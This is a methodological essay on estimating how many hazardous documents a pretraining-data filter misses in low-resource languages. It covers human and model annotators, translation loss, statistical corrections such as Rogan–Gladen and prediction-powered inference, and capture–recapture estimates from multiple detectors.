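The closest evidence on what people can judge without expertise comes from *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an audit of web text. Its 51 volunteers inspected 205 collections, each in one language or a pair of languages. They labelled each line in a random sample of about 100 per collection as correct or as having faults such as the wrong language, a bad translation or no real language at all. When none of them knew a language, they used dictionaries and web searches. This could take two hours of "detective work" per sample, compared with less than two minutes for a native speaker reading good English.

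Proficient speakers had already labelled some of the same samples, so Kreutzer and colleagues could compare the non-speakers' labels with theirs. On CCAligned, a collection of text paired with translations, the non-speakers matched the speakers' labels 66% of the time when choosing among six categories. This rose to 72% with four categories and 79% when they only had to separate correct lines from faulty ones. On OSCAR, which has no translations to judge, they matched 98% of the labels with six categories.

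The pattern supports asking simple questions, but the high scores don't apply to hazards. Someone can often spot garbled text by its appearance, such as when a page is in the wrong script or repeats a website's menu. A hazardous document may be fluent and well organised, and look just like a harmless textbook page. To tell them apart, a reader has to understand the content and know what it could be used for.

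Faulty text was also common enough to find in a sample of 100 lines. In 87 of the 205 collections, less than half of the sampled text was usable. But a sample of that size would almost never contain a target document.

Before the expensive labelling starts, non-speakers can help check that the text is in the right language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that much of the supposedly Shona text in one large collection was in Kinyarwanda, and much of the supposedly Hawaiian text was in Twi, a Ghanaian language. A developer who skipped this check might report recall for Shona after testing the filter mostly on another language.

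### Working together on disputed documents

An expert and a fluent reader who can talk to each other will correct many errors either would make alone. The expert can ask whether "weza" on a page means wax or a snake, and the reader can explain a joke or a regional word. They can't do this for a hundred thousand pages, so the developer needs a rule for choosing which pages they discuss.

The reviewers of stroke treatment asked a fluent person whenever the sense of a translation was unclear. This works only if the reader notices the problem, which the readers in Balk and colleagues' study were bad at. A better method, from the protocol for *Language interpretation and translation in emergency care*, is to translate each text with both Google Translate and ChatGPT and send any discrepancies to a team member who knows the language. A developer could also refer a document for discussion whenever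 the expert's label conflicts with the label implied by the fluent reader's answers.

None of these rules catches a target that looks harmless in both translations and in the reader's answers. To look for such cases, the pair can also discuss a random sample of undisputed documents, preferably ones with technical terms. Finding none in a few hundred would still be weak evidence.

Discussion also poses a security risk, because the expert's questions may teach the reader which details make a document dangerous. This work therefore needs the most carefully vetted people. It helps if the reader and the expert each record a label before they talk, because a fluent reader may defer to the expert even about what a sentence means.

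### Measuring what each substitute loses

A developer can test all three methods in a language that has qualified experts, such as French. Experts first label a set of French documents by reading the originals. Other people, who don't see those labels, then label the same documents using each method. In this invented example, the set contains 200 targets and 2,000 other documents, many of them harmless pages on similar subjects.

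| Method | Targets recognised, of 200 | Other documents wrongly labelled, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading a machine translation | 172 | 4 |
| Fluent reader answering questions | 150 | 30 |
| Both, discussing disputed documents | 186 | 2 |

Annotator sensitivity is 86%, 75% and 93%. With 200 targets, these figures are fairly precise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 86% figure is about 81% to 90%. The targets should not all be documents that the filter removed, because people may also find those easier to recognise.

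The false-positive rates are harder to use. Two errors in 2,000 is the same one-in-a-thousand rate that made a recall of 80% look like 7% in the earlier example of the careless reader. By the rule of three, even zero errors in 2,000 documents would not rule out a rate of 0.15%.

False targets are easy to remove. In a random sample of 149,000 kept documents, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand produces about 149 false targets alongside about three real misses. A vetted translator can translate all of those documents in full for the expert to read again. Hidden targets are much harder to recover, because they could be anywhere among the other roughly 148,850 documents. The test in French is most useful for estimating how many hidden targets there are.

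That estimate may be too optimistic if readers know they are taking a test. About one in 11 documents in the test set is a target, compared with one in 50,000 among the kept documents, and people pay more attention when they expect to find something. The developer can reduce this problem by mixing the test documents into the ordinary workload.

Experts who read the originals will also disagree with each other, and the developer should not attribute that disagreement to translation. In *Terminology for describing the 24-h cycle of physical activity*, all 33 reviewers were native or academically proficient readers of the languages they covered and had passed a trial screening, but their median agreement on which full texts to include was only 63%. Balk and colleagues cite a pilot study in which raters using Google Translate agreed on 73% of 11 German articles. The tasks were different, but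 the comparison shows why at least two experts should label the French originals independently.

A loss measured in French may be a poor guide to the loss in Maltese. Languages with many experts also tend to have good translation software, so the developer is testing the substitutes where they are likely to work best. Fluent readers also differ between languages in education and in whether they learned technical subjects in their own language or in English. Even on the simple choice between correct and faulty lines, non-speakers' accuracy in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit ranged from 64% for Turkish to 96% for Bambara, a language of Mali with far less digital text, an order that the languages' resources alone would not have predicted.

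A harmless technical subject can help the developer check whether a translation loss measured in French applies to Maltese. Maltese-speaking nurses or farmers can label pages about wound care or beekeeping from the originals, while English-speaking specialists in the same subjects label the translations. The developer can run the same test in French. If the specialists reading translations miss 5% of the beekeeping pages from French and 25% of those from Maltese, the French figure for hazardous documents is too favourable for Maltese. If the two losses are similar, using the French figure is more reasonable, but the developer is still assuming that hazardous pages in Maltese are no harder to translate than pages about beekeeping.

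## Language models as annotators, and correcting for their errors

A strong language model can do much of the reading. The developer gives it the written definition of a target document and a few labelled examples, then asks it to label one page at a time and give a short reason for each label. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the text stays in-house. One model can also cover languages for which the developer can't find a qualified reader.

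Model labels are also cheap enough to allow much larger samples. Suppose a page averages 2,000 tokens and the model costs one dollar per million tokens (an invented price). The 149,000 labels that would take a person about 2,500 hours would then cost about 300 dollars, and labels for all 9,950,000 kept documents in the running example would cost about 20,000 dollars.

A model with safety training may refuse to label some pages, and it is most likely to refuse the hazardous ones. Dropping those pages from the sample would also drop the filter's misses among them, so counting every refusal as a flag is safer.

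### Agreement with people in different languages

Most of the evidence on how well models label text in different languages comes from a related task, in which one model judges whether another model's answer is safe. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in ten languages by government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. The institutes gave translated prompts to two models and used a third, unnamed model to judge the answers. People who knew the relevant language then judged the same answers.

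| Language | Answers on which the model and the people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili | 5% or less each |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Japanese has far more digital text than Swahili, so a shortage of training data can't explain this order. Some of the differences may come from the annotators. Most languages had few of them and little cross-checking, so one strict annotator could have raised the Japanese figure. The test prompts also differed between languages. Outside English, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules caused the most disagreement, and the Cantonese test didn't include any.

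The most common reason for disagreement was that an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. Web pages can follow the same pattern. For example, a page might tell readers never to keep bees without taking a course, and then explain everything they need to know to keep them.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 answers in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.67), but neither figure is high. The annotators checked only about 250 answers per language, which is too few to draw strong conclusions about any one language.

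GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models seem to do better. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with two human raters on 300 answers in ten languages and found a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. For English, it was about 0.96. The sample had only 30 answers per language, and native speakers rated only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali ones. For the other non-English languages, the raters used Google Translate, so they may have missed anything lost in translation.

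In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), two native speakers of each of five languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, checked labels on 1,000 lines of model answers. The speakers agreed with each other at a kappa of at least 0.80, and Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed with them less. No published comparison of this kind seems to cover the strongest models available in late 2026.

There is little research on low-resource languages in general. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed a large archive of language-technology papers. Of the 650 papers that mentioned models as judges, only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of the 33 didn't check the judge against people or reference answers, and some of the others checked it only in English. In one case, researchers built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only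 in English, where it was least likely to fail.

The survey left out studies in which models label existing text, which is closer to what a filter audit needs. *Universal NER v2* (2026) reports results for three models on one such task, marking the names of people, places and organisations. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.497 against human annotations, while human annotators scored 0.741 against each other. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did, so they would have found only 40% to 70% of the names even if every name they marked was correct. Finding names is a different skill from recognising a page's subject, but the results show that a model can miss far more in one language than its average score suggests.

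The wording of the prompt can also change the labels. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, gave four older open-weight models the same texts to rate from 1 to 5, in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's ratings by 0.83 points on average and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest drop in any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt chosen on English pages, or with one model, will work in other languages or with other models.

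### Why agreement says little about rare documents

High agreement can also come from the mix of documents. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that when judges give nearly every answer the same label, such as "safe", raw agreement is high but means little. Accuracy has the same weakness when used to evaluate a filter.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it depends heavily on how common targets are. A model that recognises 90% of targets and wrongly flags 0.10% of other documents has a kappa of 0.90 against the true labels when half the test documents are targets. On the kept documents, where one in about 50,000 is a target, its kappa is 0.03, because almost everything it flags is harmless. A kappa of 0.64 or 0.83 on chatbot answers therefore doesn't measure how well a model would find a filter's misses. The developer needs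 the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately, in each language.

### Screening biology papers for dual-use research

The closest published work on hazardous subjects is *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, by Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026). They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, for research that someone could misuse. A keyword list picked out 2,361 papers. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. Sharma and colleagues flagged the 232 papers whose average score on at least one criterion was 3 or higher.

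Agreement between the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Only 8 criteria reached 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest on the criteria about whether an abstract contained particular kinds of practical detail, and a narrow definition of a target depends on that kind of judgment.

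Labels can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. A model that always reads the Polish "weza" as a snake instead of beeswax will give the same wrong label every time. Sharma and colleagues also scored the papers with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, whose repeated runs agreed with each other about as well as GPT-4.1's did. Its average score was 0.19, while GPT-4.1's was 1.16. At least one of the models must be far off, but we can't tell which because nobody had people check the scores on a large scale.

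As a control, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random papers that the keyword list had excluded, and the average score was 0.02. These papers are in effect a small sample of kept documents. Even if none of the 500 would have been flagged, by the rule of three up to about 300 of the 50,352 excluded papers could still deserve a flag. If the 1,000 scored papers are typical of the 2,361 that the list selected, about 550 of the 2,361 deserve one. The keyword list's recall could then be as low as 64%, even if the model's labels are all correct.

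### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the developer knows how often an annotator errs, they can correct the total without correcting individual labels. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the method to language models, using a set of human-labelled examples to estimate the error rates.

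An annotator flags some real misses and some harmless documents, so:

share flagged = sensitivity × miss rate + false-positive rate × (1 − miss rate)

Solving for the miss rate among kept documents gives:

miss rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the running example, let the model label all 9,950,000 kept documents, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%. It flags 180 of the 200 misses and about 9,950 harmless documents, or 10,130 in total. The correction starts from the share flagged, which is 0.10181%:

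(0.10181% − 0.10%) ÷ (90% − 0.10%) ≈ 0.0020%

This gives 200 misses, which is correct. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the false-positive rate makes the result badly wrong. The table shows the results when the developer assumes a rate of 0.10% and the true rate is slightly different.

| True false-positive rate | Documents flagged | Corrected estimate of misses | Estimated recall |
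|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9,135 | −907 | impossible |
| 0.10% | 10,130 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.11% | 11,125 | 1,307 | 38% |

One extra false alarm in every 10,000 documents raises the estimate from 200 misses to about 1,300, and one fewer makes it negative. Assuming a sensitivity of 90% when it is really 80% changes the estimate only from 200 to 178. In simulations of disease surveys, *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) also found that when a disease is very rare, false positives cause nearly all of the gap between the measured and true rates.

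Testing the annotator on more harmless documents isn't practical. To get the standard error of the estimate down to about 100 misses, the developer would have to measure the false-positive rate on about 12 million documents known to be harmless, but the whole language has only 10 million documents.

An early Covid survey in Santa Clara County, California, had a milder form of this problem. According to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020), 1.5% of people tested positive for antibodies, and the test had a false-positive rate of about 0.5% on samples known to be negative. At that rate, about a third of the positives would be false, compared with 98% of the flags in the filter example. When the analysis allowed for uncertainty about the false-positive rate, zero became one of the two most plausible regions for the infection rate.

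Using error rates measured in another setting adds a further risk. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large marked two other models' answers to the same biology questions. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate, the divisor in the formula, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. This happened when only the model writing the answers changed, and moving from French to Maltese changes much more. In the filter example, even a difference of 0.01 percentage points in an error rate matters.

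### Having an expert read the flagged documents

A simpler solution is to have an expert check everything the model flags. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recommends the equivalent for disease surveys, which is to give everyone who tests positive a second, independent test. At a minute per document, checking the 10,130 flagged documents would take about 170 hours, compared with about 166,000 hours for all the kept documents. The expert finds the 180 real misses and discards the rest, so the developer no longer needs to know the model's false-positive rate.

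Running the same model again is a poor substitute for the expert, because it will probably make many of the same mistakes. If no expert reads the language, an expert can read translations instead, but then the expert's errors add to the model's. At the 86% sensitivity from the earlier example, the expert would recognise about 155 of the 180 misses, and the model and expert together would have a sensitivity of about 77%.

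The expert never sees 20 of the filter's 200 misses because the model failed to flag them. Dividing the 180 confirmed misses by the model's sensitivity of 90% gives the right total, but the developer has to know that 90% is correct. The table shows how much the estimated total depends on that figure.

| Model's sensitivity to the filter's misses | Estimated misses, if the expert confirms 180 | Estimated recall |
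|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 82% |
| 90% | 200 | 80% |
| 60% | 300 | 73% |
| 30% | 600 | 57% |

This is far less fragile than the correction for false positives. A developer who is unsure whether the sensitivity is 60% or 90% still learns that recall is between 73% and 80%. But the sensitivity is usually measured on a translated or generated test set, and weaknesses in that test set carry over to the recall estimate. If the model finds 95% of translated targets but only 50% of pages by native writers, the estimate will be too high.

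A small sample is not enough, because even 149,000 random documents that the filter kept contain only about three misses. To make full use of a cheap annotator, the developer has to run it on most of the collection.

### Prediction-powered inference

The methods so far need error rates measured in advance. Prediction-powered inference estimates the model's net error directly, from a random sample of the same documents. The model labels every document, people label a small random sample, and the difference between their labels corrects the model's total:

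estimated targets = documents flagged − N × (false flags − overlooked targets) ÷ n

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that people labelled. "False flags" and "overlooked targets" are the model's errors in the n labelled documents.

The method works well for a common subject. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of a million pages are about biology, and the model flags 120,000. People label 2,000 random pages and find that the model wrongly flagged 50 and overlooked 10, a net overcount of 40. The estimate is 120,000 − 1,000,000 × 40 ÷ 2,000, or 100,000 pages, with a standard error of about 3,850. Without the model, people would have to label about 6,000 pages to get an equally precise estimate.

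The correction is right on average however bad the model is, as long as people correctly label a random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples it also gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction, if both use the same human labels.

With very rare targets, the method can do worse than ignoring the model altogether. In the running example, the model flags 10,130 kept documents, and people label a random 10,000. The model will have wrongly flagged about 10 of those, and each false flag lowers the estimate by 995:

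| False flags in the sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|
| 9 | 1,175 |
| 10 | 180 |
| 11 | −815 |

The number of false flags easily varies by three or more from one sample to the next, so the standard error is about 3,150 misses. With the 10,000 human labels alone, the standard error is 446, so adding the model's labels makes the estimate about seven times less precise. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns more generally that inaccurate predictions can make this kind of estimate worse.

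PPI++, a refined version, guards against this by weighting the model's labels. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The formula given by Chen, Lu and colleagues puts the best weight in the filter example at about 0.018. That weight avoids the damage, but it reduces the variance by less than 2% compared with human labels alone.

It helps more if an expert first reads all the documents the model flagged and removes the false ones. People can then look for misses the model overlooked in a random sample of unflagged documents. But only 20 of the nearly 10 million unflagged documents are misses, so a sample of 10,000 has a 2% chance of including even one. The other 98% of the time, the estimate is 180 misses, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. But by the rule of three, there could be almost 3,000 more, and recall could be as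 low as 20%.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with real data in *Pro-Active Inference*. They tested several ways of combining predictions with a limited number of labels on 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. Three of the methods used predictions to choose which transactions to label. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, the 95% confidence intervals from these methods contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time. The intervals from ordinary prediction-powered inference and a plain random sample, which both label transactions chosen at random, did so 92% of the time.

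Wu and colleagues suspect that part of the cause was 39 fraudulent transactions to which the prediction model had assigned less than a 1% chance of fraud. A method guided by those predictions is unlikely to pick these transactions for labelling. When it picks none of them, the estimate is too low and the interval too narrow. Fraud was almost 80 times as common in this data as misses are in the filter example.

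### Blind spots that the annotator shares with the filter

The 39 frauds, 17% of the total, were overlooked when the same model guided both the search and the estimate. A filter and a separate annotator can have the same problem if they fail on the same documents. Both may have learned mostly from English and may rely on the technical vocabulary of scientific papers, so both could miss a page in plain Maltese with no Latin names.

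Suppose the annotator flags 900 of the 1,000 targets in the running example, and an expert removes all its false flags. The table compares the case where the annotator's errors are unrelated to the filter's with the case where they mostly fall on the same documents.

| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised among the 800 removed targets | 720 | 790 |
| Recognised among the 200 misses | 180 | 110 |
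| Overall sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Misses after dividing by 90% | 200 | 122 |
| Estimated recall | 80% | 87% |

The annotator's overall sensitivity is the same in both columns, so an ordinary test of the annotator would not reveal the difference. Shared errors make the filter look better than it is. If the annotator recognised none of the filter's misses, the filter's recall would appear to be 100%.

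The risk is greatest when the annotator's labels were also used to train the filter, as Llama's were in *Deep Ignorance*. If Llama consistently labels a certain kind of hazardous page as harmless, the classifier learns to keep such pages, and a test that uses Llama's labels on other pages counts this as correct. The classifier could get a perfect score while letting through every page of that kind.

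A developer can avoid this by choosing an annotator that comes from another company and played no part in building the filter. That should help, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. For example, the three models that marked too few names in Hebrew and Korean came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. No study seems to have measured how often a hazard filter and a model annotator miss the same documents.

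The annotator can also read each page in both the original and a machine translation, and flag it if either version looks hazardous. A model that knows little Maltese may recognise the subject in English, and reading the original helps when the translation loses the important word. This doubles the cost and gives the expert more false flags to read.

A direct check is to measure the annotator's sensitivity on documents that the filter is known to miss. In the earlier translated test set of 500 targets, the filter caught 430 and missed 70. Suppose the annotator recognises 98% of the 430 but only 42 of the 70, or 60%. Its sensitivity on the whole set is about 93%, but 60% is the right figure for correcting the number of misses, because those documents all got past the filter. With only 70 documents, the 95% confidence interval for that 60% runs from 48% to 71%. If an expert confirmed 110 misses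 among the kept documents, the corrected total would be between about 155 and 230, and recall between 78% and 84%.

This check covers only blind spots that the test set contains. If the filter and the annotator both fail on local slang that no translation from English would produce, neither the 70 documents nor reading more kept documents with the same annotator will reveal that shared failure.

A developer who runs the annotator on every kept document will probably also remove whatever it flags. The annotator then becomes part of the filter. In the table above, this would raise recall to 98% if the errors are unrelated and to 91% if they are shared. But the same annotator can no longer measure that recall, because it has already flagged every miss it can detect.

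## Estimating misses from the overlap between detectors

If an annotator misses the same targets as the filter, the filter's recall looks too high. A second detector that works differently can give a better estimate, even if it doesn't find every target. The developer runs the filter and the second detector on the same collection, has people confirm which flagged documents are targets, and counts the targets that both found.

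### From fish to documents

Biologists use this calculation to estimate animal populations. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Suppose a biologist catches 200 fish, marks them and releases them, and a later catch of 100 fish includes 20 marked ones. Since a fifth of the later catch is marked, the 200 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the population is about 1,000 fish.

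For documents, the marked fish are the targets that the filter found, and the second catch is the targets that the other detector found. Let N be the unknown number of targets, n₁ the number the filter found, n₂ the number the second detector found, and m the number both found. If the filter catches the same share of the second detector's targets as of all targets, then:

m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N

The right-hand side is the filter's recall, so recall is m ÷ n₂. Solving for N gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

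N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the filter finds 800 confirmed targets, the second detector finds 500, and 400 appear in both sets. The filter's estimated recall is 400 ÷ 500, or 80%, and the estimated total number of targets is 800 × 500 ÷ 400, or 1,000.

| | Second detector found | Second detector missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter found | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Filter missed | 100 | 100 (estimated) | 200 (estimated) |
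| Total | 500 | 500 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |

The estimated number of items both detectors missed is the product of the numbers each found alone, divided by the number both found (400 × 100 ÷ 400 = 100). Law Department Management Blog's *Clever and easy mathematics* recommends this shortcut to lawyers for estimating how many relevant documents their reviewers missed.

The recall estimate doesn't use the 800. People need to check only what the second detector flagged, which is far less work than reading random kept documents. But the second detector has to search the whole collection, including the documents the filter removed. In the example it misses half the targets, which doesn't bias the estimate as long as the ones it finds are typical.

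Chance error is also modest. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 969 to 1,031 targets, so recall would be between 78% and 83%. The interval is much wider when there are few targets. If the second detector found only 10 targets and the filter had caught 8 of them, recall could be from about 44% to 97%. In small languages, the second detector may often find this few.

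### Breaking the assumptions

These intervals are valid only if both detectors searched the same collection, the developer correctly matched the documents that both found, every document counted is a target, and the filter is as likely to catch the second detector's targets as any others. In each row below, the language actually has 1,000 targets, of which the filter caught 800.

| What goes wrong | Second detector's count | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated recall |
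|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 50 of the second detector's finds come from an older copy of the collection and are no longer in it | 500 | 360 | 1,111 | 72% |
| 20 shared documents go unmatched | 500 | 380 | 1,053 | 76% |
| 50 harmless kept documents count as targets | 550 | 400 | 1,100 | 73% |
| The second detector favours documents that the filter misses | 500 | 350 | 1,143 | 70% |
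| Both detectors favour the same easy documents | 500 | 475 | 842 | 95% |

The developer can largely prevent the first three errors, which make the filter look worse than it is. Giving each document a fixed identifier before either detector runs prevents the errors caused by the older copy and the unmatched pages. False targets inflate the total by a predictable amount. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, notes that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true total divided by the other list's precision. The same correction applies here. The second detector's precision after checking is 500 ÷ 550, so the estimate is 1.1 times the true total.

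If different people confirm each detector's finds, they may apply different definitions of a target. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) describe a legal review in which seven teams independently judged the same 28,000 documents. The teams unanimously called only 9% of the documents responsive (meaning they had to be handed over) and another 34% non-responsive. Low overlap between two lists can therefore result from disagreement about the definition rather than from missed documents. The same people should judge all the flagged documents without knowing which detector flagged them. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* warns that when assessors know or can guess the earlier decisions, nobody can calculate a limit on the resulting error.

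The error in the last row is the most dangerous because it makes the filter look better than it is. The two detectors together found 825 targets, and the formula estimates that about 17 remain, but the actual number is 175.

### Why easy documents cause trouble

Two detectors can flag too many of the same documents even if neither influences the other. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 targets are easy to detect, perhaps because they are long and full of scientific terms, and 400 are hard.

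| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Filter found | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Second detector found | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Both found | 450 | 25 | 475 |

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* calls two searches independent if one searcher finding an item doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. The detectors in the table meet that definition. Among the hard documents, the filter catches half of those that the second detector found and half of those that it didn't. But 90% of the second detector's finds are easy, compared with 60% of all targets, so testing the filter on those finds overestimates the share of all targets it catches.

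If the developer can tell the two kinds apart, estimating each separately solves the problem. The filter caught 450 of 450 easy documents, which gives a total of 600, and 25 of 50 hard ones, which gives 400. These add up to the correct total of 1,000. Length and type of website are natural features to sort by, but sorting can't correct for features the developer hasn't thought of.

Keyword searches tend to retrieve long documents more often than short ones. In *Estimating Deep Web Data Source Size by Capture-Recapture Method*, Lu and Li searched 20,000 newsgroup posts with random dictionary words and retrieved 13,600 results, counting repeats. About 2,300 of these came from the longest 1% of posts, and the searches rarely retrieved many of the short ones.

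A strict threshold on the second detector has a similar effect. The detector then flags few documents, so people have less to check, but the highest-scoring documents are likely to be the ones any filter would catch.

### Documents that leave no trace

Now suppose the language has another 300 targets, written in local slang that neither detector can recognise. The filter still finds 800 targets and the second detector still finds 500, with 400 found by both. The estimated recall is still 80%, but the true recall is 800 ÷ 1,300, or 62%.

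A better formula can't fix this, because every count is the same with or without the 300 documents. Fewster (2015) makes the equivalent point about wildlife, where a population probably includes animals that nobody ever saw and that can't appear in the data. If some fish never swim near a net, catching and marking more of the others won't reveal them. The same is true of targets that both detectors flag but that the people checking them don't recognise.

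A random sample of kept documents doesn't depend on either detector, so it could include the slang pages, but it would have to be very large.

### Choosing a second detector

The best partner for a filter is one that fails for different reasons. Four kinds are practical in a single language.

| Detector | How it finds a beekeeping page | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list written by native speakers | The page uses local words for hives and wax | Pages that describe the subject without its usual words |
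| Embedding search | The page is close in meaning to known beekeeping pages | Pages unlike the known ones, or in a language the embedding model handles badly |
| Links and citations | A known beekeeping page links to it or cites it | Isolated pages, such as scanned leaflets |
| Classifier run on translations | Its English translation looks like beekeeping | Pages whose key terms the translator gets wrong |

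Links are probably the most useful addition to a filter that reads text, because following them doesn't require understanding the language. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* gives some evidence for this from medicine. A search of two large databases missed 46 of the 302 studies that earlier reviews had included, but 24 of those 46 were in the reference lists of other included studies. If the developer follows links only from targets that the filter caught, however, the search will tend to stay among similar pages, so starting from websites that a native speaker suggests would be safer.

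An embedding search has the same problem if all its examples are documents that the filter removed. It can also share the filter's weaknesses if both use the same multilingual model. Ali and colleagues' quality filter did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque, and a second detector built on the same embeddings would probably do worse in those languages too.

Two classifiers trained on the same English labels are a poor pair for this estimate, even if their designs differ. Both learn to rely on the same features, so they tend to miss the same pages. Running one of them on translations changes its input but not the features it relies on. Their detections will overlap heavily, so the formula will give a high recall estimate even if both miss many pages. In the extreme case, a copy of the filter would flag exactly the same pages, and estimated recall would be 100%.

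In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, the researchers did not assume that two of their four tests were independent of each other, because both measured the same biological process. A developer of hazard filters could likewise decide which detectors are related from how they work, before looking at the counts.

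### Three or more detectors

With two detectors, the developer observes three counts: the targets found only by the first, only by the second, and by both. The Lincoln–Petersen method uses all three to estimate three unknowns (the total number of targets and each detector's recall), so the counts can't also be used to test whether the detectors are independent, which the method assumes.

Three detectors give seven counts, from "only A" to "all three". Estimating the total and the three recalls uses four of these counts, and the other three can measure how strongly the detectors in each pair depend on each other. The model that uses all seven counts assumes there is no dependence among all three detectors together, which the data can't test. Simpler models leave out some of the pairwise dependences.

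The choice of model can greatly change the estimated number of misses. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a comparison by Rücker and colleagues, who estimated how many articles two medical reviews had missed. For one review, a model chosen by hand gave 82 missed articles and an automatic method gave 127. For the other, the figures were 140 and 188, and their 95% confidence intervals barely overlapped. Wesson et al. (2022) also warn in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* that the wrong model can produce implausible totals.

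Chao's estimator avoids choosing among the pairs. It uses only f₁, the number of targets that exactly one detector found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found:

targets that no detector found ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If most of the hazardous documents found were each flagged by only one detector, there are probably many more that every detector missed. The estimate allows some documents to be harder to find than others, so it is a lower bound on the number missed. A filter's recall calculated from it is therefore an upper bound.

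### How far estimates fell from known totals

Most published uses of this method have no true total to compare with. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, looked for clinical trials in one diabetes journal by searching a database and by reading the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that both methods had missed 2 of them. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles* reports that a review in surgery found 40 articles and missed an estimated 3. Either figure for missed articles could be too low if both searches missed the same kind of article, as Spoor and colleagues acknowledge.

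The most informative test is in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024). The test used 94 collections of papers in which earlier reviewers had identified every relevant one. Four classifiers of different types and a random sampler each selected papers to read in turn, and the overlap between the five lists gave a running estimate of the total number of relevant papers.

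In one example, 500 of 2,481 papers had been read and 92 relevant ones had turned up. Of those 92, 40 had been found by exactly one detector and 33 by exactly two. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24, relevant papers still missing, for a total of 116, compared with a true total of 120.

The average results were less good. Bron and colleagues ran each collection 30 times and stopped each search when estimated recall reached 95%.

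| Basis for the estimate | Average true recall | Runs that really reached 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Chao's formula | 84% | 10% |
| A regression version that uses all the counts | 88% | 19% |
| Upper confidence limit on the total, Chao's formula | 96% | 70% |
| Upper confidence limit on the total, regression version | 95% | 59% |

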